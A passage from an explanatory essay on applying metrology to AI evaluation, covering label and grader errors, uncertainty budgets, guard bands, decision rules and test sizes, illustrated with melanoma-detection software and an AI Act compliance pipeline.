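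A producer could avoid this problem by certifying only the lesions on which every expert agrees, but that would make the test too easy. Suppose 40 of the company's 400 melanomas are borderline cases, and the software finds 28 of them, along with 344 of the other 360. Without the borderline cases, its sensitivity rises from 0.93 to 0.956. The labels would be more reliable, but the photographs would be less representative of the patients whom the software will examine. The producer would do better to keep the borderline cases, publish how the experts voted on each one, and report results for the two groups both separately and together.

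### What wrong labels do to an accuracy figure

Consider a test with two classes, such as melanoma and harmless. The system's true accuracy is a, and a share e of the labels is wrong. The tester counts an output as correct when it matches the label. This happens when both are right and also when both are wrong, since with only two classes two wrong answers must be the same. If label errors are independent of the system's errors,

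observed accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

With a true accuracy of 0.93 and 3% of labels wrong, this gives

0.93 × 0.97 + 0.07 × 0.03 = 0.9021 + 0.0021 = 0.904

The system appears to make more than a third more errors than it really does. Solving the equation for a gives the correction:

a = (observed accuracy − e)/(1 − 2e) = (0.9042 − 0.03)/0.94 = 0.93

The correction relies on independence, which is often a poor assumption. A lesion that misleads a pathologist may well mislead the software, particularly if the same pathologists labelled its training data. If c is the share of cases in which both are wrong, then

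observed accuracy = a − e + 2c

The true accuracy is 0.93 in every row of the table below, and 3% of the labels are wrong.

| Share of cases where both are wrong | Observed accuracy | After the "correction" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (errors never coincide) | 0.900 | 0.926 |
| 0.0021 (independent errors) | 0.904 | 0.930 |
| 0.015 (half of the label errors) | 0.930 | 0.957 |
| 0.03 (all of the label errors) | 0.960 | 0.989 |

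In the last row, the software has learned the pathologists' mistakes, and repeating them counts as being correct, so the observed accuracy is already too high. The correction raises it further. A tester who knows only that 3% of labels are wrong, and observes 0.93, can conclude only that the true accuracy is between 0.90 and 0.96.

### Bias and the uncertainty that remains

The 400 photographs in the melanoma example are all labelled "melanoma", so sensitivity is calculated slightly differently. Suppose earlier audits suggest that 12 of the 400 are really harmless moles, but nobody knows which. If the software flagged none of the 12, it found 372 of 388 real melanomas, a sensitivity of 0.959. If it flagged all 12, it found 360 of 388, a sensitivity of 0.928.

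Because there is no reason to prefer any value in this range, the best estimate is the midpoint, 0.943. Moving from 0.93 to 0.943 corrects a bias, and the GUM requires the tester to make this correction. The remaining standard uncertainty is half the width of the range divided by √3, as in any Type B evaluation with a rectangular distribution. This gives 0.009, which is close to the 0.008 assumed for labels in the uncertainty budget.

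In the budget, however, the sensitivity stayed at 0.93 and the label correction was zero. With 12 mislabelled moles, a zero correction would be right only if the software had flagged about 11 of them, making nearly all the same mistakes as the pathologists. A provider who enters zero should explain why. Widening the interval instead of correcting the estimate would still leave the interval centred on the wrong value.

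The audit has its own uncertainty. In the two-class test with an observed accuracy of 0.904, suppose a panel rereads 100 random cases and finds three wrong labels. The estimated error rate of 0.03 has a standard error of 0.017, which gives the corrected accuracy a standard uncertainty of about 0.016, twice the 0.008 in the budget. The panel would need to reread about 380 cases to reach 0.008. The calculation also assumes that the panel is always right.

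The choice of cases to reread also affects the measured sensitivity. Companies have a motive to recheck the 28 melanomas their software missed. Any that turn out to be moles leave the count, so rechecking only these cases can raise the sensitivity but not lower it. An honest audit also includes rereading a random sample of the 372 hits.

Even that would not find melanomas that pathologists had labelled as harmless, because those were never in the set of 400. The five changed diagnoses in the second-opinion study show that such cases exist, and such cases may be unusually hard to recognise. If the company's hospitals had overlooked 14 melanomas and the software had missed all of them too, the software's sensitivity would be 372/414, or just under 0.90. The company therefore also has to reread some of the slides labelled harmless.

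### Label errors in AI benchmarks

An error rate of 3% is realistic for AI benchmarks, and some have much higher rates. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks. Each task's "label" is a set of automatic tests that a correct solution should pass. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its models often failed and found that at least 59% had tests that rejected working solutions. That implies at least 16% of all 500 tasks were faulty, though the 59% rate itself doesn't apply to the whole benchmark because OpenAI chose tasks its models had failed. Such errors lower scores, so the independence formula would not describe them.

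In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers to chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult questions written by experts. Experts commissioned by the benchmark's developers reviewed a similar group of questions and disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The gap between the two estimates suggests that auditors of hard questions can disagree about the right answer, as pathologists do about borderline slides.

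The best-known audit, *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021), used an algorithm to pick out suspicious labels in ten popular test sets and had crowd workers check them. It estimated an average error rate of at least 3.3%, and about 6% for the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. It also found that wrong labels could change which model came out ahead. Larger models sometimes scored better than smaller ones on the original labels but worse on the corrected ones, as would be expected if they had learned the labellers' habits. The corrected labels are themselves majority votes, so they are improved conventional values rather than true values.

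### AI models as graders

In many language-model benchmarks, the answer is a paragraph or a piece of code with no fixed label to match, so a second AI model decides whether it is acceptable. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) helped this practice gain acceptance. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts about which of two answers was better 85% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 81% of the time. Current graders are far more capable, but agreement with people on which answer is better doesn't show that a grader can recognise a wrong answer.

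Graders are particularly likely to share errors with the system under test. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong on one leaderboard, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options, wrong answers chosen at random would match only a third of the time. A grader that makes the same error as the system will tend to mark the system's wrong answer as correct.

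Suppose a system answers 80% of questions correctly, and the grader misjudges 5% of all answers. If the grader's errors are independent of the system's, the measured score is 77%. If the grader's only errors are accepting wrong answers, the measured score is 85%. The grader is 95% accurate in both cases, so knowing its accuracy is not enough to correct the score.

The tester needs two error rates: r, the share of correct answers that the grader rejects, and w, the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then

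true accuracy = (score − w)/(1 − r − w)

In the second case r is 0 and w is 0.05/0.20, or 0.25, so the formula gives (0.85 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.80. The formula works even when errors coincide, provided people estimate r and w by marking a random sample of this system's own answers. Rates estimated from another system's answers may not apply.

The marked sample acts as a calibration of the grader. Metrologists do not object in principle to calibrating software this way, and JCGM's 2023 draft gives the example of a neural network that reads printed characters. But the calibration applies only to one version of the grader with one set of instructions. If a supplier updates the model, the tester needs a new sample, and the people who mark it become the next link in the traceability chain.

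### Reference datasets and their certificates

A national institute or similar body could provide labels that everyone uses. The National Physical Laboratory, which has proposed that metrology institutes supply benchmark datasets, is also involved in MAIBAI, a European project on how to assess AI that detects disease in images, with mammography as its example. Germany's institute, PTB, runs a service called TraCIM that, according to Zeuner and Couvreur, supplies test data for checking the software that evaluates measurements. Much of that software performs calculations, such as fitting a circle to a set of points. Mathematicians can work out the right answers to these calculations to any required precision, but they can't work out the right label for a mammogram this way.

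"Calibrated measurements" would solve only part of the problem for skin images. An institute could calibrate the cameras for colour and scale, which would remove one reason why results differ between hospitals, but the diagnosis would still come from a panel.

A common reference can be useful without being true, though. Nordin and colleagues give the example of colour results for two different body fluids, which are comparable if both trace to the same colour chart. Until 2019 the kilogram was defined as the mass of one metal cylinder near Paris, and laboratories worldwide could compare their results because they traced them to that cylinder. A single, well-documented set of melanoma labels could likewise let AI companies compare their results. It would also let buyers compare products, which they cannot do when each company uses its own pathologists.

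Reference photographs would be harder to maintain than the metal cylinder, which remained usable for more than a century. Companies can train on a public dataset, so an institute would have to keep its photographs secret, replace them from time to time, and compare each new set with the old one. A single panel's labelling habits would also become the standard for the whole market, and products that imitated them would get the best scores.

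A certificate makes some of these problems visible. For the melanoma photographs, a useful one would state:

- how many pathologists read each slide, how each of them voted, and which consensus rule the panel used
- which edition of the diagnostic criteria they followed, and when they read the slides
- how many lesions the panel excluded because it could not agree
- the estimated label error in each direction, with the size of the audit behind it

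An audit that finds no errors means little if it checks too few labels. If 3% of the labels were wrong, a random check of 20 would find no errors 54% of the time. It takes 99 labels without an error to rule out an error rate of 3% with 95% confidence, and 299 to rule out 1%. An institute could afford an audit of this size more easily than a small company could, which is perhaps the best argument for a shared dataset.

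### What would make two accuracy figures comparable

Metrologists distinguish between comparable and compatible results. Results are comparable if they trace to the same reference. JCGM gives the example of measurements of the distance to the Moon and the distance from Paris to London, which are comparable because both trace to the metre. Two results for the same measurand are compatible if they differ by less than a chosen multiple of the standard uncertainty of their difference.

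Suppose one laboratory reports a sensitivity of 0.93 for the melanoma software, and a second reports 0.88 from its own patients and pathologists, both with an expanded uncertainty of 0.040. If the two results are independent, the expanded uncertainty of the difference is √(0.040² + 0.040²), or 0.057. The difference of 0.05 is smaller, so the figures are compatible. But this doesn't show that they are comparable, because the second laboratory's pathologists might call more borderline lesions melanoma.

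An exchange of slides would test that directly. Both panels would read the same few hundred slides, including harmless and borderline ones, without seeing each other's diagnoses, and would reread some of the slides months later. M-Path had pathologists reread the same slides at least eight months later, which makes it possible to separate a pathologist's own inconsistency from disagreement between pathologists.

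The laboratories would then score one fixed set of software outputs against each panel's labels. Any change in sensitivity would come from the labels alone. If each panel's labels contribute an independent standard uncertainty of 0.008, as in the budget, the two sensitivities should usually differ by less than

2 × √(0.008² + 0.008²) = 0.023

A difference of 0.02 would support both laboratories' uncertainty budgets, while 0.04 would mean that at least one of them had underestimated its label uncertainty. The laboratories should repeat the exercise with several products, since software trained on one panel's diagnoses may do well on that panel's labels and badly on the other's. Each laboratory would also do its own run of the software on the same image files to check the rest of the process.

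If the figures passed these checks, a buyer could reasonably compare them. Two panels with the same training could still share a mistake that no exchange between them would reveal. Including some archived slides with their original diagnoses would at least show whether the standard had changed since the last comparison, as it did at Massachusetts General Hospital.

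## How much uncertainty a pass or fail decision can bear

Suppose everyone accepts the melanoma company's result, a sensitivity of 0.93 with an expanded uncertainty of 0.040. The interval runs from 0.89 to 0.97, which includes values below the required 0.90, so someone still has to decide whether the software passes. Metrologists leave the choice of 0.90 to others because it is a value judgment. Once it is fixed, they can calculate how likely the decision is to pass software that falls short or fail software that meets the requirement. A regulator or customer can then say how much of that risk is acceptable.

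### Limits, guard bands and conformance probability

JCGM 106, the 2012 guide to conformity assessment, distinguishes the tolerance limit, which bounds the permissible true values, from the acceptance limit, which bounds the measured values for which an item is accepted. The interval between the two limits is called a guard band.

One of the guide's examples is a metal container for soft drinks, which must withstand a pressure of at least 490 kPa. A technician pumps in water until it bursts and obtains a bursting strength of 509.7 kPa, with a standard uncertainty of 8.6 kPa. If a normal distribution around the measured value y describes what she knows about the true value, the conformance probability for a lower tolerance limit T is

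Φ((y − T)/u)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Here z is (509.7 − 490)/8.6, or 2.3, and the conformance probability is about 99%. (The container no longer exists, so the figure describes whether it conformed before the test.)

*Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2024), from Britain's national accreditation service, UKAS, reworks the example with a measured strength of 495.2 kPa. This is still above the limit, but the conformance probability falls to 73%, so an inspector who requires at least 95% would reject the container.

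JCGM describes three ways to place the acceptance limit. Under simple acceptance, it equals the tolerance limit, so an inspector accepts any container that measures 490 kPa or more. A container that measures exactly 490 kPa has a 50% chance of being too weak. Under guarded acceptance, the inspector raises the acceptance limit above the tolerance limit, often by 2u. A container would then have to measure at least 507.2 kPa, and the risk of wrongly accepting it would be at most 2.3%.

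Guarded rejection moves the limit the other way, for cases where a wrong rejection would be worse. For instance, police may want to be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding before they issue a ticket. If their radar has a standard uncertainty of 2% and the speed limit is 100 km/h, they should issue tickets only for readings of about 107 km/h or more.

### What counts as a decision rule

ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing and calibration laboratories, leaves the choice of rule open but regulates how a laboratory makes it. ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019) sets out the requirements. When a customer asks for a pass or fail, the laboratory must define the decision rule and agree it with the customer, unless the specification already contains one. It must document the rule and the level of risk that comes with it. Its report must identify the results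 concerned, the specification, and the rule. (ILAC was the international association of accreditation bodies. A new organisation took over its activities in January 2026, according to APAC's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated replaces IAF and ILAC*.)

ILAC expects the parties to agree on the rule before anyone measures, because the same result can pass with one guard band and fail with a wider one. A company that chose its rule after seeing 372 hits could pick whichever rule gave the answer it wanted.

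ISO/IEC 17025 does not let a laboratory ignore uncertainty, even if the customer asks it to. UKAS illustrates why with a quantity that must lie between −1 and 1 and is measured at 0.5. If the standard uncertainty is 0.1, the item almost certainly conforms. If it is 2, the probability of conformance is 37%, and if it is 10, the probability is 8%. Simple acceptance passes the item in all three cases, so a customer who offers to "accept the risk" doesn't know how large the risk is. *GUM-LPU uncertainty evaluation* (Greenwood, Bosnjakovic and colleagues, 2021) likewise concludes that simple acceptance does not satisfy the standard on its own, but does if the parties also agree on a maximum uncertainty.

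By this criterion, the ISO/IEC draft on robustness has no valid decision rule, because it only compares a measured drop with a threshold. UKAS finds that many published test standards also lack a valid rule, and tells laboratories to agree on one with the customer. It also warns about requirements for "accuracy", because people use the word to mean error, display resolution, or uncertainty.

A notified body could adopt the same practice for AI, but most Annex III providers assess themselves and so would have no outside party to agree the rule with.

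### The melanoma software against 0.90

If sampling is the only source of uncertainty, u is 0.0128, z is 0.03/0.0128, or 2.35, and the conformance probability is 99%. The full uncertainty budget also includes labels and differences between hospitals, which raises u to 0.020 and lowers z to 1.5 and the conformance probability to 93%.

Both figures may sound reassuring, but they lead to different decisions under two of the rules that ILAC lists, the ones with guard bands of 0.83U and U:

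| Guard band | Highest risk of false acceptance | Acceptance limit, sampling only | Acceptance limit, full budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (simple acceptance) | 50% | 0.900, pass | 0.900, pass |
| 0.83U | 5% | 0.921, pass | 0.933, fail |
| U (that is, 2u) | 2.5% | 0.926, pass | 0.940, fail |
| 1.5U | 0.16% | 0.938, fail | 0.960, fail |

With the full budget and a guard band of 2u, the software would have needed to find 376 melanomas instead of 372. ILAC also describes rules with more than two outcomes. Under one of these, a result of 0.93 would be a "conditional pass", because it meets the requirement but lies inside the guard band.

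The normal distribution is only an approximation here. Sensitivity cannot exceed 1, and near that limit the distribution of plausible values has a longer tail towards low values. A beta distribution describes this better when sampling is the only source of uncertainty. If the tester starts by treating every sensitivity from 0 to 1 as equally likely, 372 hits and 28 misses give a beta distribution with parameters 373 and 29, and a 97.7% probability that the true sensitivity is at least 0.90.

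The risk of false acceptance is therefore 2.3% rather than 0.9%, almost exactly the maximum that a guard band of 2u is meant to allow. The software still passes, but with 371 hits it would fail, because the beta calculation would give a conformance probability of 96.6%. The error in the normal formula is larger for small groups. For the 40 melanomas in patients with dark skin, of which the software found 37, the normal formula gives a conformance probability of 73% and the beta distribution gives 60%.

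Corrections can matter as much as the guard band. If an audit found that about 12 of the 400 lesions labelled as melanomas were harmless moles, the company could correct its estimate from 0.93 to 0.943. It would then pass with the full budget and a guard band of 2u. The correction may be proper, but the company should commit to the audit before it knows whether it needs the extra 0.013.

There is also a reasonable argument against any guard band. ILAC notes that some standards already allow for typical uncertainty in their tolerance limits. If a regulator wanted a true sensitivity of 0.87 and required a measured 0.90 to be safe, adding a guard band would count the same uncertainty twice. Whoever writes the requirement has to specify whether it applies to the true value or the measured one.

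### How many melanomas are enough

Results are fit for purpose if they allow correct decisions, so a company can work out the size of the test from the decision it has to make. It needs to choose the risk of passing software whose true sensitivity only just reaches 0.90, say 5%, and the chance of passing software whose true sensitivity is 0.93, say 80%.

The corresponding points on the normal distribution are 1.645 and 0.842. The number of melanomas, n, has to be large enough for the gap of 0.03 to cover both:

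√n = (1.645 × √(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.842 × √(0.93 × 0.07))/0.03 = 23.6

Squaring this gives about 560 melanomas, of which the software must find 516. The number needed depends heavily on how far the software exceeds the requirement. If its true sensitivity were 0.95, about 180 melanomas would be enough, but at 0.92 the company would need about 1,300.

A test with 400 melanomas was therefore rather small. Software with a true sensitivity of 0.93 would detect the required 371 only about 62% of the time, so the company needed some luck to pass even if sampling were the only source of uncertainty.

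In the NHS England evaluation of DERM, melanomas made up 2.5% of the suspicious lesions, so a company that recruited similar patients would have to photograph more than 22,000 lesions to collect 560 melanomas. It could gather melanomas faster from a specialist clinic, but the test would be less representative.

And 560 is enough only if the labels are perfect and the hospitals are all alike. Together, the labels and hospitals contribute a standard uncertainty of 0.0153. Multiplied by 1.645 + 0.842, this comes to 0.038, which is already more than the gap of 0.03. No number of photographs from the same hospitals would give the company an 80% chance of passing. It would have to recruit more hospitals, improve its labels or build better software.

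Very high requirements lead to a simpler calculation, because the software can hardly afford to miss anything. If its true sensitivity were 0.99, it would find 299 melanomas in a row with a probability of

0.99²⁹⁹ = 0.0495

Detecting all 299 cases in a test without a miss shows a sensitivity of at least 0.99 with 95% confidence. This is the smallest test that can show this, but even software with a true sensitivity of 0.995 would pass it only 22% of the time.

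Accreditation bodies do not always apply such arithmetic to classification. In one of UKAS's examples, an examiner who classifies smells must demonstrate a reliability of 99.5% in a daily proficiency test. Demonstrating that with 95% confidence would take 598 samples without a mistake, which is probably too many for a daily test. UKAS presumably means that the examiner must score 99.5% on the test, which would make this another threshold with no allowance for chance.

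### The capability index

Inspectors who verify measuring instruments often use simple acceptance but limit the uncertainty of the test. JCGM expresses this limit with the measurement capability index, the width of the permitted range divided by four standard uncertainties:

Cm = (upper limit − lower limit)/4u

JCGM quotes a criterion from legal metrology (the regulation of measurements used in trade and law enforcement) that the index must be at least 3. If a scale is allowed an error of up to 0.5 g in either direction, the expanded uncertainty of the inspector's test must be no more than a third of that.

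The requirement for the melanoma software has only a lower limit, but JCGM allows for implied limits, as with a food preservative that must be at least 99.0% pure and cannot be more than 100% pure. Similarly, sensitivity has an implied upper limit of 1, so the permitted range is 0.10 wide. The index is about 2.0 with sampling uncertainty alone and 1.25 with the full uncertainty budget, so the company's test fails the criterion either way.

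To reach 3, the company would have to reduce u to 0.0083. If sampling were the only source of uncertainty, this would take about 940 melanomas. In the full uncertainty budget, however, label uncertainty alone (0.008) accounts for 92% of the permitted variance, so the company would have to improve the labels first.

The criterion transfers rather awkwardly to AI. A scale can read too high or too low, but a sensitivity can't be too high. The permitted range also shrinks as the requirement rises. A requirement of 0.99 would leave a range of 0.01, and software with a sensitivity of 0.995 would need a test with more than 7,000 melanomas. Because the inspector still uses simple acceptance, a product with a measured sensitivity of exactly 0.90 passes, though the probability that it conforms is about 50% however good the test is.

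The rules for reference weights avoid that last problem by combining both methods. Greenwood and colleagues describe a 2 kg weight with a maximum permissible error of 3 mg. The expanded uncertainty must be no more than 1 mg, and the measured error must stay within 2 mg, which leaves a guard band of 1 mg. A regulator could likewise set both a maximum uncertainty and a guard band for AI, which would exclude very small tests without leaving decisions near the limit to chance.

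### Consumer's and producer's risk

JCGM calls the risk of false acceptance the consumer's risk and the risk of false rejection the producer's risk. Each can refer to one item or to a whole production line. The specific consumer's risk is the probability that a particular accepted item does not conform. It would be 7% if a regulator accepted the melanoma software on the full budget. The global consumer's risk is the probability, before any measurement, that an item picked at random from production does not conform and will be accepted.

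The global risks depend on the quality of what the factory makes as well as on the measurement. In one of JCGM's examples, 90% of the resistors a machine produces meet their specification. An inspector measures each one and applies a small guard band. Out of 100 resistors, the inspector accepts 83 good ones and 1 bad one, and rejects 9 bad ones and 7 good ones. The inspection cuts the share of bad resistors among those sold from 10% to about 1%, but 7 of the 16 rejected resistors were good.

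The same calculation for AI requires a guess about the products that companies submit. Suppose 100 companies each submit melanoma software for testing. In 80 cases the true sensitivity is 0.93, and in 20 it is 0.88. If sampling is the only source of uncertainty, the average results are roughly:

| Rule | Hits needed | Good products rejected, of 80 | Bad products accepted, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
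| Simple acceptance | 360 of 400 | 1 | 2 |
| 95% confidence | 371 of 400 | 30 | 0 |
| 95% confidence | 516 of 560 | 15 | 0 |
| 95% confidence | 916 of 1,000 | 3 | 0 |

With 400 melanomas, the stricter rule keeps out two bad products and thirty good ones. Only a larger test reduces both risks at once.

Whether thirty is too many depends on how bad each mistake is. Accepting a product is the better choice when its conformance probability p satisfies

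p/(1 − p) > (harm of a false acceptance)/(harm of a false rejection)

For the melanoma software with the full budget, p is 0.93 and the left side is about 14, so a regulator should accept the software if a false acceptance is less than 14 times as bad as a false rejection. A guard band of 2u corresponds to treating a false acceptance as about 43 times as bad, a 95% rule to 19 times, and simple acceptance to equally bad.

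Simple acceptance treats false acceptance and false rejection as equally bad, which is hard to defend for cancer software. Wrongly accepting a resistor lets through one faulty part, but every copy of the software has the same sensitivity, so a single false acceptance affects every clinic that buys it. Rejecting good software also harms patients who have no dermatologist nearby, so "producer's risk" is a misleading name for false rejection.

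Under ILAC's guidelines, the recipient of a statement of conformity takes the risk because the recipient specifies the rule. This makes sense for a factory that sends its voltmeters to a laboratory. With the melanoma software, the company would choose the rule, but patients would bear most of the risk of false acceptance without having agreed to it. This is a strong reason for a regulator or a harmonised standard to set the rule.

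### Second attempts and the best of many

These risks apply to a single test. Suppose a product has a true sensitivity of 0.89, just below the requirement. Under simple acceptance, it has a 29% chance of passing on 400 new melanomas. If the company can test three times, each time on new melanomas, and report only the best result, the chance rises to about 65%. With the stricter limit of 371 hits, three tries raise the chance from 0.8% to about 2%.

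Retesting is legitimate if the rule allows it. In an example from UKAS, a pressure up to 120 kPa passes, one above 130 kPa fails, and anything between leads to a retest. Such a rule should specify how many retests are allowed and how to combine the results. If the company had to pool its three tests, its product would pass under simple acceptance only by finding at least 1,080 of the 1,200 melanomas. Its chance of passing would fall to 14%, lower than for a single test.

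Choosing the best of 20 versions on one test set also raises the risk of false acceptance. An assessor who learns of this from the test logs can compensate by dividing the permitted 5% risk by 20. The winning version must then find 377 of the 400, so 372 is no longer enough. This correction is valid even if the versions tend to make the same mistakes, though it is then stricter than necessary.

The limit of 377 also makes it hard for an honest company to pass. A version with a true sensitivity of 0.93 would reach it only about 19% of the time. Testing the chosen version once on new cases is usually better, and the company can then use the ordinary limit of 371.

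### Small companies and rare groups

Guard bands based on each company's own uncertainty favour companies with large test sets. Suppose two companies sell equally safe software, each with a true sensitivity of 0.93, and an assessor applies a guard band of 2u with sampling as the only source of uncertainty. Software tested on 100 melanomas has to detect 95 of them and has a 29% chance of passing, while software tested on 1,600 has to detect 1,463, or 91.4%, and has a 99% chance.

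ILAC describes how the World Anti-Doping Agency calculates its guard band from a maximum acceptable uncertainty, so that every laboratory uses the same limit whatever its own uncertainty. Doing the same for AI would remove the difference between 95% and 91.4%, but a small company would still have to pay for a test whose uncertainty was within the maximum.

Lowering the standard of proof for small companies would move the risk to their users, who couldn't know the evidence was weaker. Sharing the cost of the test seems better. If a metrology institute or notified body kept one secret set of 1,000 melanomas and tested every product on it, a small company would face the same odds as a large one and pay only part of the cost of collecting the cases. The tester would have to limit how often each company could try.

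Rare groups are harder to test because there are few patients. Testing each of six skin types separately, with 560 melanomas per type, would require 3,360 melanomas in total. In the German study by Heinlein and colleagues, 6 of the 1,716 patients had one of the two darkest skin types. At that rate, the study's eight hospitals would need almost two centuries to see 560 such patients, and not all of them would have melanoma.

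A test needs at least 29 melanomas to show with 95% confidence that software has a sensitivity of at least 0.90, and with only 29, the software must detect them all. Software with a true sensitivity of 0.93 would do so only 12% of the time. If an assessor required this proof for every group, hardly any product would pass, even among those that work well for everyone.

Guarded rejection is too lenient. If an assessor rejected the software only on clear evidence that it fell short for patients with dark skin, the software could pass after detecting 32 of the 40 melanomas, a sensitivity of 0.80. If the company recruited fewer patients from that group, the software could perform even worse for them and still pass.

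A conditional pass is probably the best compromise. The company would have to meet the full standard overall. For each small group, it would publish the counts (here 37 of 40) and the conformance probability (here 60%) without claiming that the software meets the requirement. The regulator could then require a dermatologist to review those patients' results and set a deadline for the company to collect more cases. NICE reached a similar arrangement for DERM. This puts some burden on clinics, but patients aren't left to discover the software's weaknesses.

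### Declared thresholds in compliance pipelines

Some developers want a computer to make the pass or fail decision. In *Governance-as-Code*, Paul and Nandy (2026) propose 43 automatic checks based on the AI Act. The checks run in a deployment pipeline, the software that developers use to test each new version before release. Paul and Nandy mainly have generative systems such as chatbots in mind, and they wrote before the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems.

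The AI Act gives no number for an "appropriate" level of robustness, so they have the provider declare one:

threshold = max(floor, baseline − δ)

The baseline is the level the provider claimed in its technical documentation, δ is the largest drop the provider will tolerate, and the floor comes from a published benchmark or, eventually, a harmonised standard. The pipeline records all three numbers and their sources. For the melanoma software, a floor of 0.90, a baseline of 0.93 and a δ of 0.02 would give a threshold of 0.91.

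This is better than a threshold that nobody wrote down, because an assessor can see where 0.91 came from and object to any part of it. Paul and Nandy tried the checks on an advisory chatbot and a content generator, and found the same problems as a manual audit, eight in the chatbot and four in the generator. For the chatbot, the work took 18 hours instead of 72.

But the robustness check compares the measured pass rate directly with the threshold. Paul and Nandy describe no guard band, maximum uncertainty or minimum number of test cases for it. This is simple acceptance without a limit on uncertainty, which UKAS does not accept as a decision rule.

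The omission matters at the test sizes used. Of 200 adversarial prompts, 8% got the chatbot to give prohibited advice, which exceeded the declared threshold, so the chatbot failed. If a provider had instead declared that the chatbot must resist 90% of such attacks, it would have passed with 92%, but the probability that its true resistance rate was at least 90% would be only about 80%.

A pipeline also makes it very easy to repeat a check. A chatbot that words its answers partly at random may fail one day and pass the next with nothing changed. A developer under pressure to release may run the check again, and unless the rule covers earlier failures, only the last result counts.

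The baseline is uncertain too. If the provider measured its claimed 0.93 on 400 cases, part of any later drop may only reflect a lucky first result. A provider can also make every later check easier to pass by claiming a lower figure at the start, and only the floor limits how low that figure can be.

Paul and Nandy do use statistics elsewhere. In their check on human oversight, they calculate how many answers staff must review to detect a 5% drop in quality with 95% confidence. By that calculation, reviewing 50 of 12,000 answers a day was far too few. Their bias check uses significance tests and corrects for running eight of them at once. It would not be difficult to treat the robustness threshold with the same care. The provider would also declare a minimum number of cases and a guard band. The pipeline would compare the measured rate with the threshold plus the guard band, and would have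 to record every failed attempt.
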